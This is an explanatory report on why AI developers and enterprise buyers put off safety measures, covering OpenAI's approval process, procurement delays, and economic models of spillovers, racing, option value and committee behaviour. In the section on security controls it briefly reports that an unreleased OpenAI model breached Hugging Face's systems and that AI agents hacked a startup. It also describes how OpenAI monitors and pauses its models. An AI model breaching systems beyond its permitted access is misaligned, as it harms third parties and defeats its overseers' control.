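# Why AI developers and the organisations that buy AI put off safety measures

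## Safety measures, the people who decide on them, and the ways a decision is put off

An AI safety measure is anything an organisation adopts to lower the risk from an AI system, such as a technical safeguard, a test, an audit, a security control, or a rule about who may approve what. Developers and enterprise buyers make most of the decisions about these measures. Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and release AI models. Enterprise buyers are companies and public bodies that buy AI systems, or tools to make them safer, for their own work. Both often go without measures they know about, sometimes without anyone having rejected them.

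The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts. It lists gaps in the evidence, including what obstacles companies face in keeping their voluntary commitments and how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safeguards across different kinds of organisation.

### The main kinds of measure

A content filter is a typical technical safeguard. It screens what users type and what the model answers, and blocks whatever looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although filters use extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

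Developers usually test a model before releasing it. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, OpenAI tests it on five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. The test appears in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

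In a third-party audit, an independent party examines a system or a company against stated criteria. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that comes close to one. Four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems on site, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Whether the pilot amounts to an audit depends on how firmly OpenAI and the assessors fix the criteria beforehand.

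Security controls limit what a model, or an intruder, can reach. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and cut back accounts' permanent access rights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

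Approval rules set who must approve a model, depending on its risk. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of its policy, the chip maker NVIDIA scores the risk of its models from 1 to 5. Engineers document the lower-risk models themselves, while level 4 models need approval from a business unit leader and level 5 models from an independent committee. Other rules restrict who may use a model. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

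### One decision inside a developer

OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes the steps a proposal goes through when, for example, a safety team believes the next model needs stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company has since begun to rewrite the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026), so the current procedure may differ.

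The safety team first runs automated tests and collects the results in a Capabilities Report. The process can stall before any test, because someone has to decide that the model is in scope. The framework covers only releases with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. The work also needs staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

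The proposal then has to fit the release schedule. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, with deeper studies from time to time. These studies can include laboratory work and assessments by outside experts, which are hard to complete between two close release dates. If there isn't enough time, the company can move the date or leave the safeguard for the next version. Leaving it for the next version doesn't require anyone to refuse it. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

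The Capabilities Report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and may again ask for further evaluation before deciding. These requests put off a decision, often sensibly. The group also commits to keeping its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which biases it somewhat against safeguards that would delay a launch.

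The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without their participation, so the company can release a model while the group is still examining the safeguard. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

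Even after a safety measure is approved, engineers have to build it. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI raised its security requirements in August 2026, meeting them took substantial engineering work, and a significant number of research workloads sat idle in the meantime. The decision also comes up again as a model moves towards release, so a team can win the argument at one stage and have to make it again at the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers sandboxes (closed test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

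### One decision inside an enterprise buyer

In an invented example, an insurer's customer-service chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice about cover, and a vendor sells a tool to catch such answers. The order of steps in such a purchase varies between organisations. There is little evidence on where real purchases are delayed. Much of what follows draws on *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade association techUK of a half-day workshop of vendors, purchasing staff, lawyers and risk managers. The participants described obstacles from experience, and the summary has no figures on how common each one is or how long it lasts.

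The business unit that runs the chatbot has to ask for the tool, and it may never do so. Workshop participants reported that AI regularly becomes active in products an organisation already has under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge, and a unit cannot request protection for a system it does not know it has. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, their report on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, that reputational risk often remains a key reason to adopt safeguards where regulation is still unsettled. An insurer whose chatbot has not yet caused it public embarrassment therefore has less reason to adopt them quickly.

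If the unit does ask, the security staff want to know what customer data the tool will have access to and how well it works. According to the techUK workshop, vendors disclose too little, and buyers rarely request model cards (the documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model), largely because most purchasing professionals lack the knowledge to interpret them. A security review can be held up for weeks while staff wait for a vendor's answers, and then for longer because nobody can judge those answers.

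Legal staff worry instead about who pays if the tool misses a wrong answer and a customer loses money. Workshop participants found liability almost entirely unresolved, which leaves lawyers to work it out through contract and tort law.

Purchasing staff compare offers on a timetable that suits conventional software but, according to techUK, fits AI badly. François and colleagues found that safety tools duplicate one another, often do not work together, and lack common standards, which adds time and cost. New uses and risks also appear so quickly that the tools are hard to keep up to date. These findings mainly concern developers who build on open models, since closed models sold as an online service usually come with some filters built in. The insurer may or may not face these problems, depending on which kind of model it has.

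Some organisations then send the purchase to an AI committee, where a chain of approvals and the fear of blame can add further delays. The budget holder decides last, and may fully agree with the proposal but ask the unit to wait for the next financial year. If each of these six offices takes three weeks, the tool arrives after more than four months even though nobody has objected to it, and the chatbot answers customers without it in the meantime.

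### Refusal, deferral and partial adoption

From outside, the insurer in month three looks much like one that has rejected the tool, but the two need different remedies. An organisation that has considered a measure and refused it needs a better argument or a stronger incentive, while one that has drifted without deciding may need only a deadline.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | The insurer's monitoring tool |
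|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decides against the measure | The committee votes no and records why |
| Deferral | Puts off the decision, or puts off carrying it out | The committee asks for another review; or the insurer signs the contract and nobody installs the tool |
| Partial adoption | Applies the measure to some systems or cases only | The tool checks the website chatbot and ignores the telephone one |
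| Adoption on paper | Has the policy without the practice | The rulebook demands monitoring, and no one reads the alerts |
| Later withdrawal | Drops a measure already in use | The insurer switches the tool off because it slows replies |

Non-adoption is the wider term for not having the measure in place, whether the organisation refused it, deferred it, or never had anyone raise it. A survey that records only whether a company has a given safeguard does not distinguish between these cases.

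Actual cases don't always fit the table's categories neatly. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, as Help Net Security described it in August 2026, includes a rule about pausing suspicious activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the company's Sol model. This is deliberately partial adoption, and OpenAI widened it after concluding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Withdrawal can be hard to tell from replacement. In the 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills, arguing that continuous red-teaming (having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses) was more durable. To establish that this was a withdrawal, a critic would have to show that the red-teaming misses something the drills would have caught. Adoption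 that exists only on paper is the hardest to detect. Bengio and colleagues note that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audit exists.

### Default outcomes

The harm from putting off a decision depends on the default, which is what happens until someone decides. If a system runs during a twelve-week review, the organisation loses nothing, but its customers face twelve weeks of unreviewed risk. Keeping the system off until the review ends avoids that risk, but the organisation loses twelve weeks of use. The default also affects how long the review takes, because people who want the system have a reason to chase the reviewers if it is off and to leave them alone if it is already running.

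A default setting is narrower than a default outcome. It is the configuration a product has unless the user changes it. A default setting can create a default outcome, as when a vendor ships an update with an AI feature already on and the feature runs unreviewed.

OpenAI's practice in August 2026 is an example of a default that protects when staff are uncertain. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company applied the same principle to research environments that fell short of its new security standard. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements. OpenAI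 acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

The 2025 framework also bars OpenAI from deploying a model at its "High" level of capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a stricter standard. These restrictions apply only once someone has placed the model at one of those levels. If the automated tests stay under their thresholds, the advisory group may recommend no further action, and the release goes ahead. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do this, it must announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

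A protective default, such as withholding a model, has drawbacks for outsiders as well as for the company. OpenAI said that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. If OpenAI had withheld the model, those flaws might still be open. Releasing a model only to vetted customers is a compromise that is useful when the benefit comes from a few skilled users and the danger from everyone else.

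### When waiting is right

Putting off a safety measure is sometimes good judgement. The measure may not work, or may cost more than the harm it prevents, and adopting it early can tie up money and staff that a better one would need. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

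A developer can compare the cost of monitoring with the damage it would be expected to prevent. Help Net Security gives an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The other figures here are invented. If a developer spends $10 million a month on that activity, monitoring costs $2 million a month. Suppose a serious incident would do $500 million of damage and monitoring would prevent half of such incidents. Monitoring then breaks even when the chance of an incident is 0.8% a month, because 0.8% × ½ × $500 million = $2 million. If the chance is 2%, monitoring prevents $5 million of expected damage a month, so each month without it brings an expected net loss of $3 million. A three-month trial of the monitor before full adoption, with the system running unprotected, would therefore have to yield information worth more than $9 million to justify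 the delay. Economists call this kind of gain the option value of waiting. If the system stays off during the trial, the developer avoids the $9 million loss but gives up whatever the system would have earned or done for its users.

The answer can reverse depending on who bears the damage. Suppose $450 million of the $500 million falls on people outside the company, which economists call a spillover. At a 2% monthly chance, spending $2 million then saves the company only $0.5 million a month. The company is financially better off waiting, although the measure is still worth more than it costs when everyone's losses are counted. Nobody knows the monthly chance precisely, which is why the break-even figure is useful. People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.8%.

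Developers who put off a safety measure because it is unproven have a stronger case for delaying machine unlearning than for delaying content filters. Machine unlearning is a technique for suppressing dangerous knowledge in a trained model, but Bengio and colleagues report that it can fail under pressure and damage the model's other abilities. Content filters have a good record against ordinary misuse.

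An organisation with a good reason to wait can usually name the result that would change its mind and the person collecting it. It has set a date to decide on whatever evidence it has by then. In the meantime, it has switched off or restricted the system, or can explain why the interim risk is small. The insurer could run the monitoring tool on a tenth of its chatbot's conversations for a month and count the wrong answers it catches, and would learn more from this than from another three months of meetings. An organisation that says "we need more evidence" but does none of this is putting off the decision with no set end. Outsiders can seldom check whether a delay is justified because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

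## Economic reasons to wait

A company can weigh costs and benefits correctly and still omit or postpone a safety measure. Economists have several explanations for this, which point to different remedies. Most of them can be illustrated with a hypothetical filter that screens a chatbot's answers, costs $100,000 a year and makes a serious incident less likely.

### Harm that falls on other people

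Suppose the filter cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 6%. An incident costs the company $2 million in refunds, repairs and lost customers, and it costs other people $1 million. The filter saves the company 4% of $2 million, or $80,000 a year, but its price is $100,000, so the company does not buy it. The filter would save the company and other people together 4% of $3 million, or $120,000 a year, so the purchase would have been worth making. The $40,000 saved by other people is a spillover, which does not appear in the company's accounts.

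The example assumes that the company knows these probabilities, considers only its own money and does not have to pay for other people's losses. It would buy if it had to pay more than half of the outsiders' loss, because at half its expected saving would be 4% of $2.5 million, which equals the $100,000 price. It would also buy if the price fell below $80,000 or if it received a subsidy of more than $20,000.

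There is reason to expect that much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, though how much is an empirical question. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the accused more than the court that bought it. Some harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Others may be larger than a company or its insurer could pay for, and because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has little reason to consider any harm beyond that. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate images, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victims.

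The size of the spillover also depends on who installs the measure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to train the model further on its own data, and competes for customers. Only the firms bear the direct cost of accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

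In Tsoy's model, competition makes the firms that use AI spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The AI provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every customer at once but bargaining leaves part of that gain with the customers. In an invented example, ten firms would each gain $80,000 a year from a filter built into the AI model, and the provider could build and run one for $300,000. The filter would be worth $800,000 in total, but if the provider could recover only a third of that in fees, about $267,000, it would not build it. A minimum safety standard raises safety spending in Tsoy's model, though a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

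Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts only the harm that returns to firms as lost reputation or penalties, so the result does not account for victims whose harm has no consequences for a firm. The spillover model is also a weak explanation of delay because it predicts refusal. A company that expected to gain $80,000 from a $100,000 measure would reject it, whereas the insurer's committee in the earlier example asked for another review. Nor do spillovers explain why companies go without measures that would pay for themselves.

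### Waiting to see whether a measure works

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard text on the option value of waiting, explains why a company might delay a worthwhile investment rather than reject it. The argument applies when the company cannot recover the cost, is unsure how profitable the investment will be, and can choose when to make it. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

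A safety measure can have the same structure. Suppose now that the filter has a 50% chance of cutting the yearly risk from 10% to 2% and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Assume also that the company bears the whole $3 million, so there are no spillovers. A working filter then saves an average of $240,000 a year (8% of $3 million), or $140,000 after the fee. Connecting it to the chatbot costs $80,000 once. The company looks five years ahead, ignores interest, and cancels the filter if it doesn't work. One year of use, by this company or any other, shows whether it does.

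| Choice | If the filter works | If it does nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 5 × $140,000 − $80,000 = $620,000 | −$100,000 − $80,000 = −$180,000 | $220,000 |
| Wait a year while another company tests it | 4 × $140,000 − $80,000 = $480,000 | $0, because the company never buys | $240,000 |
| Wait a year while nobody tests it, then buy | $480,000 | −$180,000 | $150,000 |

Waiting while someone else tests the filter is $20,000 better on average than buying it now. By waiting, the company avoids a 50% chance of wasting $180,000, which is worth $90,000 on average, but gives up a 50% chance of gaining $140,000 in the first year, which is worth $70,000. If the filter has more than about a 56% chance of working, buying at once is better, even while others are testing it.

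When nobody else is testing, waiting only loses a year, so buying at once is better by $70,000. Each company therefore does better to buy if it expects the others to wait, and to wait if it thinks the chance that another company will go first is above about 78%.

The more companies there are in the market, the more reason each has to wait for another to test the purchase. Suppose identical companies decide separately, and each buys with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between buying and waiting. With two companies, each has a 78% chance of buying in the first year, and there is a 5% chance that neither does. With ten, each has about a 15% chance of buying, and the chance that none does rises to 19%. If all ten wait a year and then buy together, their combined expected gain is $1.5 million. If one buys first while the other nine wait and watch, it is $2.38 million. The first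 buyer ends up with $20,000 less than each of the others, so the nine could recruit one by paying it slightly more than $20,000 in total, which is less than $2,500 each.

Spillovers make the waiting worse. If the company again bears only $2 million of the $3 million, buying now is worth $20,000 and waiting for another company's results is worth $80,000. The company now waits if it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that another company will test the filter. If no company tests it during the year, buying has an expected loss of $10,000, so nobody buys.

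Real companies have other reasons to wait. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market after the leader can use the leader's research for free, know more about demand and face more settled regulation. François and colleagues found that safety tools work poorly together. This raises the cost of integrating a tool, and so the amount a company can waste by buying the wrong one.

The weakest assumption in the example is that one year of use shows whether the filter works. The chance of a year without incidents is 90% with a useless filter and 98% with a good one, so a company that counts only incidents would see the probability that its filter works rise from 50% to just 52% after such a year. A hundred companies that pooled their reports would see about ten incidents with a useless filter and two with a good one, but they would have to publish their failures. A single company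 can learn much faster by feeding the filter known bad answers and counting how many it catches. If such a trial showed whether the filter works before the company signed the contract, buying would be worth $310,000, less the cost of the trial, and there would be no reason to wait a year.

Dixit and Pindyck's argument also depends on which loss is permanent. In the filter example, it is the money spent on integration. When the possible harm is irreversible, as with the release of a dangerous model's weights, the same reasoning favours taking the precaution first and dropping it later if it proves unnecessary.

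### Racing against competitors

Safety measures also take time, which the filter example leaves out. A safety test that delays a release can give a rival the lead, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far that pressure could go. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

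Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so trimming gains it ε × se/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop trimming when gain and cost are equal, and this gives

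s = μ/(en),

or total safety if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and 60% with five. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because the race then depends more on skill and a team gains less by cutting corners.

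Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information can raise the risk. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% when all capabilities are public. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) later found that making capabilities public lowers the risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where skimping on safety almost guarantees a win.

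The model assumes that the race has a finishing line and that each team chooses its level of safety once. Askell and colleagues doubt that there is a finishing line, since AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also accept that arriving first may bring little advantage, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers already penalise those companies for failures.

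One reply to the race argument is that developers would often all prefer a world where everyone takes care to one where nobody does. They then have a collective action problem, which companies sometimes solve. Suppose two developers each get 4 if both take care and 2 if both skimp. If only one takes care, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A developer that puts the chance of its rival taking care at p expects 4p from taking care and 3p + 2(1 − p) from skimping, so it takes care when p is above two thirds. If a developer that skimps alone gets 5 rather than 3, skimping is better whatever p is. If instead a developer that takes care alone gets 1 rather than 0, p only has to be above one half.

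Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, all present in the example: trust in the other side, a large gain from mutual care, a small loss from being the only careful one, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a bad outcome when everyone skimps on care. They admit that in practice care comes in degrees and that companies may fail to take it without deciding to. They also think one-off games make the outlook seem too bleak, because companies that compete repeatedly can reward care and punish its absence.

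Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model repeated contact between two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at the rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the rate β with its rival's.

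Whether the firms hold back depends on the rate at which racing exposes them to disaster. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down together, firms that start level with safety research cannot keep to its pace indefinitely. If it is above (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. Between the two limits, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, in which a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Each firm therefore races if the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Faster safety research (a higher g) lowers both limits. At g = 0.9 they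 are 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes worthwhile at a much smaller risk.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that hides its newest model until release can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if that delay is short enough. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers do have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell.

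*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same pair (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), deals with firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other does. If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race on until disaster comes. If news travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. OpenAI's requirements also depend on what rivals do, since its rules say it may relax them when a rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards.

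The developers in this model and the buyers of the filter are both waiting for somebody else to act first. The buyers need only one volunteer, because a single test of the filter informs them all. But a developer that stops alone achieves little unless its rival sees it and follows, so developers need to commit together and be able to check on one another.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk and that a disaster ruins both. But an ordinary incident, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, hurts the firm responsible and may send customers to its rival, so the shared interest in restraint disappears. Race models also explain only why firms put off measures that slow them down. A filter that adds to the computing bill without delaying a release does not fit them well. In Tsoy's model, competition between firms that use AI increases safety spending.

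### Quality that buyers cannot see

Askell and colleagues argue that if companies and customers both had accurate information about a product's dangers, the market would reward safety and companies would invest about the right amount in it. Customers of AI companies seldom have that information, because they cannot inspect a large model any more than they can inspect aviation software. They could wait to see which systems fail, but they would be exposed to those failures.

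George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that such ignorance can stop trade entirely. In his example, sellers know the quality of their used cars, which is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers know only the average. Buyers value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner. Buyers will pay one and a half times that, or three quarters of p. Because this is always less than the price, no car is sold.

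Safety tools can fail to sell because buyers cannot tell which ones work. Suppose half the filters on the market save a buyer $240,000 a year and half save nothing. Buyers will pay at most the average, $120,000. A vendor whose filter works must charge $150,000 a year to cover its costs, so it leaves the market. A vendor whose filter is useless spends only $20,000, so it stays. Once buyers realise that only useless filters remain, they stop buying. To outsiders, they seem to be putting off a safety measure for no good reason.

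Buyers cannot test an audit as easily as a filter, so poor quality is harder to detect in audits. A strict audit costs more and takes longer than a lenient one, and it earns the developer nothing extra if customers cannot tell the two certificates apart. Strict auditors then lose business to lenient ones, customers learn to ignore certificates, and developers with good safety practices have no reason to pay for an audit.

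Security software offers the closest precedent. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argued that buyers won't pay more for secure software because they have no reason to believe vendors' claims about security, so vendors don't invest in it. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) has the most telling evidence on audits. It found that websites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, and the seal was most useful to sites that had no other way of gaining trust. This evidence concerns website seals of twenty years ago, and large companies buying AI tools have security staff and can ask vendors for more than a logo. But participants in techUK's workshop reported that buyers rarely request even the documentation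 that exists.

The model applies only when sellers know more than buyers. Anderson and Moore noted that software vendors often do not know how secure their own products are. Askell and colleagues expect the same of AI developers, since neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are hard to predict. When neither side knows how safe a product is, good vendors have no special reason to leave the market, and buyers again face the problem of waiting for evidence.

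Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licensing. In the filter market, a vendor with a working product could charge $200,000 a year and promise a full refund if the filter failed an agreed test. The promise would cost that vendor nothing, but a vendor with a useless filter would lose its $20,000 and so stay out of the market. The test has to give a quick result, because a year without incidents is weak evidence that a filter works.

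### What each model predicts will end the delay

These explanations can all be true at once, and none of them includes a manager's fear of being blamed for a purchase that goes wrong. Liability rules, insurance and certification could provide several of the remedies in the table.

| Model | Why the company waits | What should end the delay | In the filter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | Other people bear part of the harm | The company bears more of the harm, or pays less for the measure | It bears at least $2.5 million of each $3 million incident, or pays less than $80,000 a year |
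| Option value | Another company's experience may show whether the measure works | A quick trial, shared results, or a payment to whoever goes first | A trial before signing, or more than $20,000 for the first user |
| Competition | Precautions cost time, and a rival may not take them | Rivals commit together and can check on one another; safety research speeds up | Little effect, because the filter does not delay a release |
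| Unobservable quality | Buyers cannot tell good tools and audits from bad ones, so they will not pay for good ones | Tests that buyers trust, guarantees, and certifiers that check properly | A refund if the filter fails an agreed test |

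## How committees and fear of blame delay decisions

The economic models treat a company as one decision-maker that weighs costs against benefits. In a real company, several people have to agree, and each has a job and a reputation to protect. As a result, a safety measure that would pay for itself can be delayed for months, even when most of them favour it.

### Approval chains

Suppose the insurer's monitoring tool needs six approvals, the approvers meet once a quarter, and each has a 90% chance of approving it. If they decide independently each time, the chance that all six approve it at the same meeting is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If anyone withholds approval, the proposal needs all six approvals again at the next meeting. Approval therefore takes about 1.9 meetings on average (1 ÷ 0.53), which is nearly three months longer than approval at the first meeting. About 22% of proposals fail at the first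 two meetings and so wait at least six months after the first, and about 5% wait a year or more.

Each approver says yes nine times out of ten, so none would look like an obstacle from their individual record. If approvals stand once given, only the objectors have to review again, and the average extra wait falls from 2.6 months to 1.6. Monthly meetings would cut the extra wait to under four weeks even if everyone had to review again after an objection.

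Approvers seldom judge proposals independently of one another. If six approvers each clear 90% of proposals, the share that all six clear can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 90% if they all object to the same proposals, as they might after reading the same vendor documents, and 40% if no two of them ever object to the same one, which can happen when they want incompatible things. For example, the insurer's security staff may want the tool to store as few conversations as possible, while the lawyers want to keep them all as evidence, so any design displeases one of them.

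Approvers who tend to agree do not necessarily shorten the wait, because a proposal that fails once may fail again for the same reason. Suppose half the proposals have clear documents and half have poor ones, and each approver approves 99% of the first group and 81% of the second. The average approval rate is still 90%, and the share of proposals that pass at the first meeting rises from 53% to 61%. But a poorly documented proposal needs 3.5 meetings on average, and the average extra wait across all proposals grows from 2.6 months to 3.9.

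Poor documents may be common, given what techUK's workshop heard about vendors. If the proposer learns after a first failure what was missing and supplies it, raising each approver's chance of approving to 99%, the average extra wait drops to 1.2 months. This requires the approvers to say plainly what they objected to.

### Committees whose members want to look competent

Committee members have reasons to keep their objections to themselves. Visser and Swank's *On Committees of Experts* (2005, final version 2007) models two experts who decide whether to carry out a project. Both initially expect the project to do more harm than good, and each then forms a private opinion. A competent member's opinion is always right and an incompetent member's is no better than a coin toss, but members do not know which kind they are. Conflicting opinions cancel out, so the committee should go ahead only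 when both members think the project is good.

Outsiders see the decision but cannot tell whether it was right, so they judge the members by the decision alone. Competent members always agree, which makes agreement a sign of competence. Outsiders infer that both members favoured the project if the committee goes ahead, but that they may have disagreed if it declines. When half of all experts are competent, outsiders put the chance that a given member is competent at 60% if the committee goes ahead and 45% if it declines. If those 15 points of reputation are worth more to both members than the project's expected loss, the committee will sometimes go ahead even though their opinions conflict.

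Members also gain by hiding disagreement afterwards, since conflicting opinions show that at least one of them is incompetent. Visser and Swank cite the committee that sets American interest rates, where only 8% of votes on policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. If the insurer's committee hid its disagreement, the head of the business unit might hear only that it "has concerns", and not that four of the six members wanted the tool or what the other two disliked about it. She then couldn't fix the proposal, and it would come back to the next meeting no better.

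Concern for reputation pushes a committee towards whichever decision looked wrong at the outset, so this distortion explains delay only when members start out expecting a safety tool to be worthwhile. Turning the tool down is then the surprising decision, and a divided committee has a reason to do it. If members start out doubting the tool, the same concern makes them more willing to buy it. Similarly, a committee that at first thinks an AI release unwise has some incentive to approve it. Visser and Swank give a historical example of this kind, in which President Kennedy's advisers kept serious doubts to themselves and let the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba go ahead.

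The voting rule delays decisions more directly. An approval chain requires unanimity. In the model, unanimity serves the public well if members differ only in how much they care about their reputations and cannot misreport what they know, because the member who cares least then decides. If members also disagree about how good the project is, Visser and Swank expect unanimity to stall the committee, because the most sceptical member decides.

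*Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) tested the model in a laboratory. Half the subjects formed two-person committees and the other half rated the members' ability. In some groups the members' pay depended partly on those ratings. Raters gave higher marks to committees that carried out the project, as the model predicts. But committees whose pay depended on the ratings were no more likely than the others to carry out the project when their members' opinions conflicted. They also did not present a fully united front, since about half of the members with pay at stake made statements that partly revealed what they knew. Laboratory subjects have no career to protect, so company committees may behave differently, but the experiment gives little reason to blame much real delay on this distortion.

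### Changes that a majority would welcome afterwards

A committee can also vote down a change that would benefit most of its members, even if none of them cares about reputation. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this can happen when people do not know who will gain. In a version of their example adapted to an insurer, ten department heads vote on a monitoring tool. Six would each save 20 hours a month and four would each lose 20 hours to false alarms, for a net saving of 40 hours. Four heads already know they would gain. Of the other six, two would gain and four would lose, but none of them knows which. Each of the six therefore expects to lose 6.7 hours on average and votes no, so the tool is rejected by six votes to four.

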